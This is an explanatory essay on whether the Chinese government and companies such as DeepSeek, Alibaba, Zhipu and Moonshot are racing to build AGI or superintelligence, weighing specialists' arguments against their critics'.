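# AGI and Superintelligence as Stated Goals of Chinese AI Companies

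## The companies, the words they use and the claim in dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all mental work. The heads of four Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot, have publicly said they intend to build it, and Alibaba's chief executive has named a further stage, artificial superintelligence (ASI), as the end point. Yet many China specialists, analysts whose work draws mainly on Chinese politics, institutions and Chinese-language sources, hold that China is not racing to AGI. Whether the companies' goals refute that claim depends on what counts as racing and whom "China" refers to.

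### The four companies

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Liang Wenfeng co-founded the fund in 2015 and spent its profits on more than 10,000 Nvidia chips before American export restrictions took hold, according to CNA's *The faces behind China's AI rise*. He set up DeepSeek in 2023 out of the fund's AI research unit and took no outside money for three years. In 2026 the company raised about 51 billion yuan in June, some 20 billion of it from Liang, and then held a second round that press reports put at about 105.5 billion yuan. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) put the resulting valuation at about 615.5 billion yuan (US$91.7 billion), though DeepSeek has not disclosed the terms. Its newest models as of late 2026 are the V4 family. The company launched V4 in April, released the smaller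 V4.1-Flash in September, and updated that model on 17 October, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*.

DeepSeek's outside investors have a stake in the company but almost no voting rights. Liang's stake fell to 67.4% after the second round, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). The new investors include the internet company Tencent, the battery maker CATL and two state-owned telephone carriers, China Mobile and China Telecom. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, relayed press reports that state capital supplied 27% of the second round. 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, explained that outside investors paid into holding partnerships and received no voting rights, except for the national AI fund, a state investment vehicle, in the first round. That fund now owns 0.39% of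 the company, according to 中华网's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026).

Alibaba is an e-commerce group that runs the shopping site Taobao. Jack Ma and his partners founded it in 1999 as an online marketplace. It also has a large cloud business, so it rents out computing power as well as using it. Eddie Wu is its chief executive, and its shares trade publicly on the Hong Kong exchange. Its AI models are called Qwen. Many are open-weight, meaning Alibaba publishes the trained parameters and anyone with enough hardware can run them. AFP noted in an overview in GaúchaZH that programmers around the world like Qwen because they can adapt it freely.

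Tang Jie, a computer science professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, founded Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, in 2019 with other Tsinghua faculty and alumni. He is its chief scientist, and Zhang Peng was its chief executive in early 2025. Alibaba and Tencent invested early, and several state-led funds followed in March 2025. The company has since listed in Hong Kong, where its market value was about 490 billion yuan in July 2026, according to Herald Business' *China's AI 'big four'*. Its models are called GLM, and one of them, GLM-5.2, drew a lot of attention in mid-2026 from foreign programmers looking for alternatives to Anthropic's and OpenAI's products, according to the same AFP overview in GaúchaZH.

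Yang Zhilin, a former student of Tang's, founded Moonshot AI, also in Beijing, in 2023, four years after completing his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. In July 2026, Herald Business reported an estimate that he held 51.83% of the company, but Moonshot has sold more shares since. Its investors include Alibaba, Tencent, China Mobile and the venture firm HSG, and a recent round valued it at around US$50 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in wallstreet-online's *50 Milliarden*. Moonshot's models are called Kimi. The latest, Kimi K3.1 Pro, became available to developers on 23 October 2026, and Moonshot published the weights in November. In the company's own tests, as reported in Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, it scored 65.7% on a benchmark of command-line work, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's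 GPT-6 Astra. Companies tend to pick tests on which their models do well, so the scores are best read as a claim that Kimi is close to the leading models.

These are close neighbours. Alibaba has invested in both Zhipu and Moonshot while competing with them, and Tencent has money in all three start-ups.

### AGI, ASI and a Chinese term with two meanings

People who say they are building AGI define it differently. Wu said in early 2025 that AGI would be able to perform more than 80% of human capabilities. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, used a much more demanding definition in an essay of the same period: AI able to surpass human performance across essentially all relevant cognitive domains. Liang's definition may be broader still. In July 2026 he gave investors a roadmap to AGI that ends with embodied intelligence, meaning AI that acts in the physical world through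 robots, according to 钛媒体's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*. A system could meet Wu's definition years before it met Liang's. Two executives who both forecast AGI in five years may therefore be predicting very different systems, and it makes little sense to compare their dates without their definitions.

ASI is AI that exceeds people across nearly all mental work. Alibaba uses the term for AI that also improves itself. This is called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then repeat the process. Self-improvement matters to the question of a race because it could let a small lead grow, which is more reason to care about who builds ASI first. Without it, a competitor who builds ASI a year later may have lost only a year.

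The Chinese term for AGI is tongyong rengong zhineng (通用人工智能). Rengong zhineng means "artificial intelligence", and tongyong means "general" or "in general use", so the term can refer to intelligence that is general in the way a person's is or in the way a general-purpose tool is. Chinese policy documents and company statements use it in both senses.

In the spring of 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, called for the development of tongyong rengong zhineng, which many readers abroad took to mean AGI. A couple of months later an opinion article in People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, referred to the Politburo's meeting and explained the term. As ChinaTalk recounted, the article contrasted it with specialised AI, which does a single job such as recognising faces, and described it as still in its early stages. On that reading ChatGPT was already a crude example,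 and the leadership was asking for more and better systems of that type rather than a machine that could match the human mind.

The article is a newspaper's gloss and can't prove what the leaders had in mind, but it shows that the weaker reading was a natural one for an informed Chinese writer. Translators usually have to decide from context. "General-purpose AI" is the safer translation when a text contrasts tongyong rengong zhineng with narrow, single-purpose AI, and AGI is right when the text compares it with human ability, as Tang does when he writes of teaching machines to think like humans.

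### The claim and five tests for it

The claim in dispute is that Chinese actors do not think in AGI race terms. It arose in response to American statements that presupposed a race, such as OpenAI's description of China as "determined to overtake us by 2030". ChinaTalk presented the disagreement as a dialogue between a Believer, who thinks China is sprinting to AGI, and a Skeptic. It judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy, but warned that this assessment dated from early 2025 and that the evidence could change.

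"Race terms" bundles several beliefs together, and an actor may hold some of them without the rest. Taken apart, the claim gives five tests:

1. The actor seeks AGI in the strong sense, a match for people across nearly all mental work.
2. It expects AGI within years.
3. It believes that arriving first is decisive, so that whoever comes second cannot make up the loss.
4. It sees the United States as the rival to beat.
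5. It commits money, people and computing power on a scale that fits those beliefs.

The field's slang already covers part of this list. ChinaTalk defined an "AGI-pilled" person as someone who thinks that AI could surpass people, that it will probably do so within years rather than decades, and that this justifies large-scale investment. This definition includes the goal, the date and the money, but not the rival or the prize for coming first, which turn a research programme into a race. A company can therefore be AGI-pilled without racing the United States.

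A laboratory can sincerely want AGI and still fail the other tests. The director of one hypothetical laboratory wants to build a machine that can do any mental work a person can. She thinks the field still lacks two or three fundamental ideas and that the machine will probably arrive around 2060. She also expects whoever finds those ideas to publish them, and every serious group in the world to have its own version within a year or so. Her laboratory passes the first test, but it fails the second because 2060 is decades away, and the third because being a year late would do her little harm. It fails the fourth because she sees American researchers as a source of useful papers. Her budget will also look modest, because she has good reason to train students and try out odd ideas, but none to buy a hundred thousand chips that will be obsolete long before she needs them.

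If she comes to think AGI is five years off but still expects everyone to share it, she may well hurry because there is useful work to do, but she has no special reason to try to beat anyone. If she instead keeps the date of 2060 but decides that the first to build AGI will dominate the rest, she ought to care a great deal about her country's universities and chip factories, and rather little about who has the best chatbot this year. She has a strong motive to race only if she believes both that AGI is near and that the first to build it will dominate, and even then her rival could be another laboratory in her own country.

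That last possibility is plausible in China. In September 2026, DeepSeek put V4.1-Flash on sale at so steep a discount that shares in Zhipu, Alibaba and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, plummeted in Hong Kong, The Straits Times reported. A company in that market has good reason to move fast whether or not it is thinking about Washington, so speed alone is weak evidence on the fourth test.

Spending is also ambiguous, because an actor can spend heavily on AI without AGI in mind. ChinaTalk's Skeptic made this point about the US$47 billion third round of China's state semiconductor fund, which ordinary economic or military aims could justify just as well. Alibaba can buy chips because its cloud customers want to rent them. Conversely, a company that believes in AGI may spend little because it cannot raise the money or get the chips, and an observer who looks only at the total will wrongly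 conclude that it does not believe. The fifth test therefore needs evidence about what the actor could have spent and why it spent what it did.

The tests aren't wholly independent. Someone who expects AGI soon, and thinks it will create the largest industry in the world, has a reason to invest heavily and has probably wondered who would own that industry. A founder's statement that his company aims at AGI is therefore some evidence that the other tests are met, though how much depends on what else he has said and done.

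### China as a government and China as companies

Asking "Is China racing to AGI?" also treats a country as one actor. ChinaTalk called this a flaw in the question, because start-up founders in China dream of AGI while policymakers put practical gains first. Each of the five tests can give different results for the government and a company, or for two companies.

Whether the Chinese leadership's views or the companies' views matter more depends on the question. Some people fear that China might use or threaten force if its leaders thought the United States was about to build superintelligence and gain a permanent advantage. The state makes decisions about war, so this risk depends on whether the leadership believes in AGI and thinks coming first is decisive. Liang's opinions matter here only to the extent that they influence the leadership. But the companies largely decide how large a model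 to train, which research to pursue and when to publish the weights, so a forecast of when a Chinese model will match the best American one should rest mostly on what the companies want and can afford.

Some questions involve both the Chinese government and the companies. Beijing would have to sign any agreement with Washington to slow AI development, and the companies would have to keep to it. The state can also delay a release. Baidu, the search company, showed a first version of its chatbot Ernie in March 2023, then waited months for the regulator to finish its rules and grant a licence before opening the service to the public. The delay applied to the public service, which is different from deciding what Baidu could train.

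The state owns the carriers that bought into DeepSeek and the fund that holds a direct stake, but Liang keeps control of the company, and it would be a mistake to infer either his aims or the government's from the other's. Officials can still influence such a company without votes or a board seat. Moonshot, for example, is dissolving its Cayman Islands holding company before its planned share listing because Beijing has been pressing Chinese firms to give up such offshore structures, wallstreet-online reported.

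## The specialists' case that China is not racing to AGI

The specialists' case rests mainly on what the Chinese government publishes and what it pays for. A government that wanted AGI first and soon would have to set ministries, provinces and state funds to work on it, and some trace of that effort ought to show. The specialists find a different effort, to put existing AI into factories, hospitals and offices. Their argument has four steps:

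1. A government's priorities show in its official texts and its budgets.
2. China's texts and budgets favour diffusion, the spread of existing AI through the economy, over building much more capable AI.
3. A government racing to AGI would put capability first.
4. The Chinese state is therefore not pursuing AGI as a race.

Most of the specialists don't state the third step, though their conclusion depends on it. A government could promote diffusion for growth this year and still want to reach AGI first, and its plans for hospitals would look much the same either way. The conclusion also concerns only the state. Some specialists say the same of Chinese companies, but that claim needs different evidence.

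### What the texts and budgets show

In *China's AI Strategy* (8 May 2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that Chinese policymakers care far more about near-term adoption than about AGI. He was responding to Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University, who had asked at a panel on US-China competition why the American lead in AI had not already done more to destabilise relations. Krejsa said that if he were Xi Jinping and heard the American laboratories' forecasts, he would find that lead "nearly intolerable". As evidence for his view, Rinehart cited the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI, whose official message was to keep development application-oriented, and the 2024 meeting of China's legislature. Most delegates at that meeting regarded AGI as remote from economic reality, although some had called for an AGI moonshot a year earlier.

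Beijing's calm supports the specialists' case, but more than one belief could explain it. Chinese leaders may think AGI is decades away, or they may want AGI and expect to copy it within a year of its arrival in America. Their calm does suggest that they don't believe the first country to build AGI will win permanently.

Government spending also supports the specialists' case, though less clearly than the policy texts do. Beijing wants AI to be a US$100 billion industry by 2030 and to create more than US$1 trillion of additional value in other industries, according to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a June study of Chinese industrial policy. A ministry can measure progress towards these economic targets without any view on AGI. RAND described the discussion in Beijing as "less abstract" than Washington's talk of a race. But it also found that the state funds model development, backs laboratories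 and subsidises computing power, all of which a company that wanted AGI could use. The spending is better evidence that the government supports the whole industry, from chips to robots, than that it has chosen diffusion over capability.

Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China and Taiwan on the White House's National Security Council, made a narrower claim about timing. He said the government was focused on the benefits of AI "in the here and now and in the near future", and that nobody should assume the Communist Party had "bought into the idea that AGI is imminent". He accepted that Beijing aims to "catch up and surpass" the United States. Selina Xu, a China technology analyst, went further and said the government's official publications contain "no clear acknowledgment of AGI at all". Like Gewirtz, she was speaking of the state rather than companies. Her statement holds only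 if tongyong rengong zhineng, an ambiguous term used in official texts, always means general-purpose AI there rather than AGI.

Official texts may be silent on AGI because leaders don't expect it, or because they expect it and prefer not to discuss it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, gave a reason to believe the first explanation in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (The Wire China, 14 September 2025). They reported that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent and regarded current methods as a promising but probably inadequate step towards it. They named none of these advisers, so readers have to trust Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's knowledge of the field.

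They also cite the government's response to Chinese companies' success. In 2024, Zhipu's GLM-4 and then DeepSeek's V3 matched the best Western models, according to The Wire China. That would have been a natural time to start a crash programme for AGI, but the government instead did more to promote adoption through its AI Plus programme. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a major investment like the Manhattan Project.

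Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, supplied the missing support for the third step in *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), a newsletter essay dated 15 February. He argued that Chinese policymakers treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. "Nobody 'won' the internet," he wrote, and the question was who could make the most of it over the long run. If leaders think this way, they mean to compete through diffusion and have little reason to run a separate race to AGI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave a similar account in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 article in Transformer. He said the Party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now.

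These specialists agree partly because they share sources. Chan presented the RAND study to High Capacity's readers, and he also wrote the Brookings commentary that specialists often cite for the claim about companies. He, Rinehart and RAND all relied on the April 2025 study session. Their agreement carries some weight because they read the documents closely, but they are a small group reading the same few texts.

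### Whether Beijing could be racing in secret

An argument from published documents could miss a programme that the government has hidden because of its importance. Chan replied that official bodies in China already use the term tongyong rengong zhineng in public, and that state-run institutes in Beijing and Chongqing have it in their names. If Beijing wanted to conceal an interest in AGI, it would probably also have stopped company founders from talking about it so often. He then named three things an observer could watch that should look different if the state were racing.

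The first piece of evidence is chip imports. After Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, Beijing limited purchases to protect its own chipmakers. In his 2026 essay *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society noted that remarks by Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, suggested China had not yet bought any. A government that expected AGI within three years would hardly turn such chips away. This is the best evidence on the list, but it counts only against a short race. If Beijing expected the contest to last fifteen years, it might well accept slower progress now so that no foreign embargo could stop it later.

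Chan also found no sign that Beijing was centralising computing power by taking over data centres from Alibaba or Tencent. That makes a single state-run AGI project unlikely, but it is weak evidence on whether Chinese companies are racing each other. American companies kept their data centres too, and the specialists say those companies are racing.

His remaining indicator is openness. Beijing promotes open-weight models, and the leading Chinese laboratories keep publishing theirs. If the leadership thought the first to build AGI would dominate the rest, it would be odd to let companies hand their best work to American rivals. But a country that trails gives away less by publishing than the leader would, and it gains foreign users in return. Chan said that a sudden shift on these indicators would be worth noticing, so events could overturn his claim.

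### An American race with China as the reason

Ó hÉigeartaigh also claims that American companies are racing each other to AGI. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," he wrote in a 2025 paper quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). He argued that the stronger claims of a race with China come almost entirely from the West, and that many of the people who promote them stand to gain from the investment and light regulation that follow. He and Loke described Chinese AGI as a "spectre" that American companies use to justify their own race.

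The Transformer article, which draws on a later paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others, collects examples of China being invoked in American arguments about AI. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, including in every proposal. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models, warned that it would let China take the lead.

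All this is good reason to distrust what American companies say about Chinese intentions. It doesn't settle what those intentions are, because the companies could profit from a claim that is also true.

The specialists also judge the two countries by different evidence. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves noted that the Trump administration seemed sceptical of AGI. Judged by its officials' statements, Washington might not count as racing to AGI either. The American race that the specialists describe consists of companies' spending and chief executives' forecasts, so a fair comparison would set these beside those of Chinese companies.

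In September 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke mentioned DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot as publishers of open models but did not discuss their founders' goals. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told an interviewer in 2024, "Our destination is AGI." Ten days after the article appeared, Eddie Wu said in a speech that superintelligence was Alibaba's end point. The article showed that the Chinese state was probably not racing to AGI, but its title made the claim about China as a whole.

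### From the government to the companies

In *China is running multiple AI races*, published by Brookings in early 2026, Chan extended the claim to companies. China's AI companies "are playing a different game", he wrote. He said they are also rushing to build first-rate models but, "with some exceptions", naming Liang and Wu, talk less about AGI as a turning point in history. He described them as competing on efficiency, on adoption and on building AI into physical products such as cars, phones and robots. He attributed this to a shortage of chips and money and to the government's steering of the industry towards practical uses.

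He is right about what the companies do, but their goals are harder to infer from that. Moonshot, for example, trained a model to work with numbers stored in four bits, which cuts the memory it needs. DeepSeek redesigned part of its V3.2 model so that it nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on hard reasoning tasks, probably with far less computing power. A company that wanted AGI but couldn't buy enough chips would pursue this kind of efficiency, and so would a company that only wanted cheap chatbots.

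Robots are ambiguous for a different reason, since some in China see work on them as part of the way to AGI. Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI, argued in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that Chinese thinking about AGI tends towards systems that learn by acting in the physical world. Zhang Peng of Zhipu describes the idea as building a brain, giving it hands and feet, and feeding the results of its actions back into the model. Liang's roadmap, which ends in embodied intelligence, fits this pattern.

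Graylin made the broadest version of the claim, using the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together but either can catch a hare alone. In his version, the United States pursues the stag, which is superintelligence, while China catches hares, which are practical uses of AI. The comparison assumes that one country cannot reach superintelligence alone, and Graylin gives no reason to think that. He describes Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot by where their revenue comes from or where they compete, and leaves out their stated goals.

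The scope of the published claims varies a good deal, and so does the treatment of founders who say they want AGI.

| Source | Date | Whom the claim covers | Founders who aim at AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rinehart | May 2025 | Policymakers | Not mentioned |
| RAND | June 2025 | Government | Companies listed without their goals |
| The Wire China | September 2025 | "China", argued from the state and its advisers | Companies mentioned for their open models |
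| Chan | February 2026 | Government | Five named, as a contrast with Beijing |
| Brookings | Early 2026 | Government and companies | Liang and Wu named as exceptions |
| Graylin | 2026 | Government and companies | Companies described by their business |
| Transformer | May 2026 | Government and companies | DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba named, with investment judged small |

### How many exceptions the claim can bear

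Two exceptions matter more because China has few leading developers. RAND's chart of the Chinese industry gives seven examples at the level of foundation models, the large general models on which other products depend: the start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax, and the model families of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. In his February essay, Chan quoted or described the heads of five of the seven, all four start-ups and Alibaba, as pursuing AGI. That part of the chart omits ByteDance, one of the biggest spenders, but adding it would still leave five out of eight.

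Chan's two pieces are hard to reconcile. In the newsletter he wrote that many of China's top private-sector AI leaders talk openly about pursuing AGI, "and quite frequently". In the Brookings commentary he wrote that AGI was "less discussed", with exceptions. He may have meant the heads of the leading laboratories in the newsletter and the whole industry in the commentary. Thousands of Chinese firms sell robots, delivery drones or hospital software and have no interest in AGI, but the same is true of most American AI firms, even though OpenAI is seeking AGI.

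So the count refutes the version of the claim that says most leading Chinese developers have some other goal, but they could still want AGI without racing for it. Showing that would take evidence that they expect AGI later than the Americans do, see less benefit in being first, or commit less to it. Chan offered evidence for the first two. He observed that Chinese technology leaders do not give the very short timelines that American ones do. Developers also have less to fear from arriving late if they believe they can catch up quickly, and Chan quoted Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, as saying that Chinese teams can rapidly replicate a technical path once someone has validated it.

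Transformer based its case on investment. It acknowledged that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have voiced AGI ambitions, but said their investment "remains a fraction of Western labs'". Zhipu had raised about US$2 billion, including its share listing, while Microsoft alone had put US$13 billion into OpenAI. That comparison is already dated. If press reports of DeepSeek's second round are right, its two rounds of 2026 raised about 156.5 billion yuan (roughly US$23 billion), more than Microsoft had put into OpenAI. The wider gap is still enormous. Chan put the announced AI spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at US$650 billion for 2026. But he attributed part of that gap to a shortage of chips and money, so it is weak evidence of what the companies want.

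Graham Webster of Stanford University also saw a difference in outlook. He told Transformer that in the United States, achieving AGI is "a heroic narrative" about one laboratory or system that leads humanity into a new era. He did not find that narrative in most Chinese discussion. This difference in tone is useful to know, but it is weak evidence by itself that China is not racing to AGI, because many ambitious companies are run by people who describe their work without drama.

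### How the position changed during 2026

Chan and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had done most to set out the case, both narrowed or qualified it. In written testimony to Congress in April 2026, Chan attributed the goal that "is not to achieve AGI" to Chinese policymakers. In May, Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-author conceded the founders' AGI ambitions but defended the claim that China is not racing on grounds of scale and definition. China's five-year plan of March 2026 includes a promise to explore paths to tongyong rengong zhineng, but the Transformer article treats the wording as too cautious to amount to a commitment.

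By September some specialists thought the older view of the companies was out of date. Derek Thompson, an American journalist, interviewed a dozen experts for *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) and reported that certainty was weakening. One reason was a leaked transcript of a May investor meeting, which showed how committed Liang was to AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told him that Chinese firms care more about AGI and recursive self-improvement than most people believe, and called himself "an outlier" for thinking so. He said companies other than DeepSeek and Moonshot were discussing self-improvement on shareholder calls. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* had already reported that DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of every department and that Zhipu planned to spend the proceeds of a mainland China share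 listing on AGI.

Sheehan still held the specialists' view that AGI is not why Chinese leaders prioritize AI, but he put more emphasis on how high a priority AI had become. He told Thompson that AI was now "far and away the technology they care the most about", but that Chinese leaders did not judge each advance by whether it brought AGI closer, as Americans do.

Two later works make more modest claims. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, who cite Ó hÉigeartaigh's work on the race narrative, wrote in October that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Their "yet" leaves room for China to change course, and a country could fit their description while its companies raced to AGI. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argued that Americans overrate China's position because they treat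 "ambitions as achievements", when evaluations still put Chinese models months behind. She is right that a founder's goal doesn't show he can reach it, but a company can be behind and still be racing, so her evidence bears on who is ahead rather than on whether China is racing.

Chinese officials and official publications now also say more about advanced AI. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that a top Chinese official presented AI in September 2026 as the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, which fits Gewirtz's account of a state that wants to overtake America. It also reports that China's internet regulator warned in 2025 of sudden leaps in intelligence that might lead AI to compete with people for control. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Party's journal of theory, warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI might come to threaten human survival.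 Sheehan called this the strongest language on that risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong. Warning about such a machine is very different from planning to build one, and some readers took the article as the journal's own opinion. But the article makes it much harder to repeat Xu's statement that official publications contain no clear acknowledgment of AGI.

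## Two replies to the specialists: China is racing, or its companies and state differ

Some critics reply that China is racing to AGI and that the specialists have misread the evidence. Others accept the specialists' account of the government but not of the companies. Both groups start from the fact that the heads of leading Chinese companies say they want AGI, but they disagree about what this implies about the Chinese state.

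### The case that China is racing

Companies, not ministries, build China's best models. If the people who decide what to train are aiming at AGI, then China is in practice pursuing AGI, even if officials write about using AI in factories and hospitals. Those who hold this view can also explain the evidence against it. Officials may sound restrained because they don't want to alarm Washington, and Chinese companies may train on small clusters of chips because American export controls stop them from buying more.

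Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, built the case from Chinese documents. Matthew Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, published the brief on 1 October, a week after Eddie Wu's speech on superintelligence. He argues that a government need not choose between diffusion and capability, and that Beijing wants both because diffusion brings growth and legitimacy while frontier research gives China a general intelligence under its own control. His argument challenges the weakest step in the specialists' argument, that a government racing to AGI would put capability first.

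Johnson argues that Beijing does have the second aim, starting with the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which lists general AI among its research subjects. In 2018 Xi Jinping told scientists to venture into AI's "uncharted zones". In 2020 the Beijing city government and the science ministry backed the new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), and in 2023 the city promised to pool computing power and explore new paths to tongyong rengong zhineng. By April 2025 Shanghai had its own programme, and Xi was urging the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI.

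This is fairly good evidence about the cities and institutes, which at least used the term, but weaker evidence about the central leadership. Johnson concedes that Xi did not use the term in his 2018 speech, but says the speech "presupposed AGI ambitions". He also reads the AI Plus plan of August 2025 as making "applied AGI" a national benchmark, although, as Transformer pointed out, the plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The plan promotes agents and large general models, which Chinese companies already sell. So Johnson shows that plans for diffusion are compatible with a search for AGI, but much of what he calls AGI is what the specialists would call general-purpose AI.

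### From a company's goal to a nation's

Johnson also infers the state's views from its companies, taking DeepSeek's R1 model and Wu's statement as signs that "the Party-state now views general intelligence as both attainable and necessary". The reasoning is that Chinese companies answer to the Party, so a chief executive who announces such a goal is probably stating the Party's own.

The head of a large Chinese company would be unwise to campaign publicly for something the leadership opposed, so Wu's speech is decent evidence that Beijing tolerates superintelligence as a corporate goal. But Beijing might do so because it shares the goal, or because it sees the speech as harmless sales talk from a firm that is building useful data centres. Wu could have given the same speech in either case, so it does little to show which is true.

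A looser version of the inference counts China as pursuing AGI because its leading developers do, just as people say that America is racing when they mean OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This treats the two countries alike and makes no claim about the Party, but it supports a conclusion only about the companies' goal. Someone who uses it to predict what Beijing would do in a crisis is again making a claim about the Party.

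### What American companies and officials claim

American laboratories and officials have claimed more often and more loudly than anyone else that China is racing. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans", according to Transformer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that allied countries should scale up AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. OpenAI told the Trump administration that it wanted American-led AI to prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling him that "America Must Win the AI War".

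Most of these statements concern what would happen if China built AGI first. Amodei has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if allowed to. That may be true, and it is a reason to fear a Chinese AGI, but it doesn't show that China is trying to build one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the Chinese Communist Party would wake up to AGI, which implies that it had not yet done so.

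The word "race" also changed meaning between administrations. Senior Biden officials worried that whoever reached AGI first would gain lasting dominance. Trump's AI Action Plan opens with a race for "global dominance in AI", but David Sacks, then his AI adviser, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". That makes the race a contest for customers, which China is plainly in, and the specialists who stress diffusion would agree.

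Other American statements are vague about what winning would mean. In a clip from Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, said America "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", without saying what would count as losing. In another clip, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, judged who was ahead, calling China second and "trailing substantially".

Some American analysts do plan for a Chinese AGI. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) advised policymakers to rehearse how the United States might stop China from developing it, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. This advice could be sensible even if a Chinese AGI were unlikely, because being unprepared would be so damaging. So it is weak evidence that China is close to AGI or even trying to build it.

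A military programme would be the hardest to detect. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a leading specialist, has acknowledged that he has no insight into China's defence sector, according to *PLA Daily Translation*, a post on LessWrong. His argument therefore covers the civilian state and the companies, and is less certain for the army.

### The search for AGI by other routes

William Hannas, formerly the CIA's senior expert on open Chinese sources, argues that China is pursuing AGI, and his argument relies little on what company founders say. He and his colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argue that Americans who compare the size of language models are focusing on the wrong competition.

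*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes general AI as a "state-sponsored goal" that China pursues by several routes at once. Besides language models, Chinese scientists work on embodied AI and on brain-inspired AI, which copies how neurons connect and learn. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, thinks larger models still have a long way to go but that human-level AI will need to be "embodied in the world". Zhu Songchun, who runs BIGAI, is much harsher, comparing China's achievements with language models to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. If Zhu is right, huge clusters of chips matter less, and their absence would be weak evidence about China's ambitions. Hannas told The Washington Times (2025) that human-equivalent AI would sooner or later have to be embodied, and added, "China gets this."

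The team also checked whether Chinese scientists' papers matched their speeches. It searched for work since 2021 on both general AI and language models, found 78 papers, discarded 15 as off topic and picked out 24 that address the faults keeping language models from becoming general. Some fit the thesis well, such as a proposal by Zhu and a colleague to test for AGI through physical and social tasks. Others, such as a survey of why chatbots make things up, could have come from any laboratory trying to improve its chatbot. The team had no American sample for comparison, so the papers can't show that Chinese research leans further towards AGI than American research. An earlier CSET study of Chinese papers from 2018 to 2022 found mostly routine applications, but it also found enough work on the precursors of AGI to conclude that China's stated intent was genuine.

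State money supports these other routes. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025), in *Wuhan's AI Development*, reported that China's top state-funded institutes are exploring them alongside large models. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *China's Embodied AI*, listed more than two years of official plans and conferences. The most telling item is an October 2024 guide from the National Library of Standards that grades embodied intelligence in stages, with AGI as the last. But Beijing's plan for 2025 to 2027 sets targets of some 10,000 robots and an industrial cluster worth 100 billion yuan, and a city that only wanted a robot industry would set such targets too. *Embodied AI*, from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, treats the national push as a way to transform the robotics industry and spread AI through society. Hannas and his colleagues would say that China is pursuing both these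 aims and AGI, but officials can meet the robot targets without getting any nearer to AGI.

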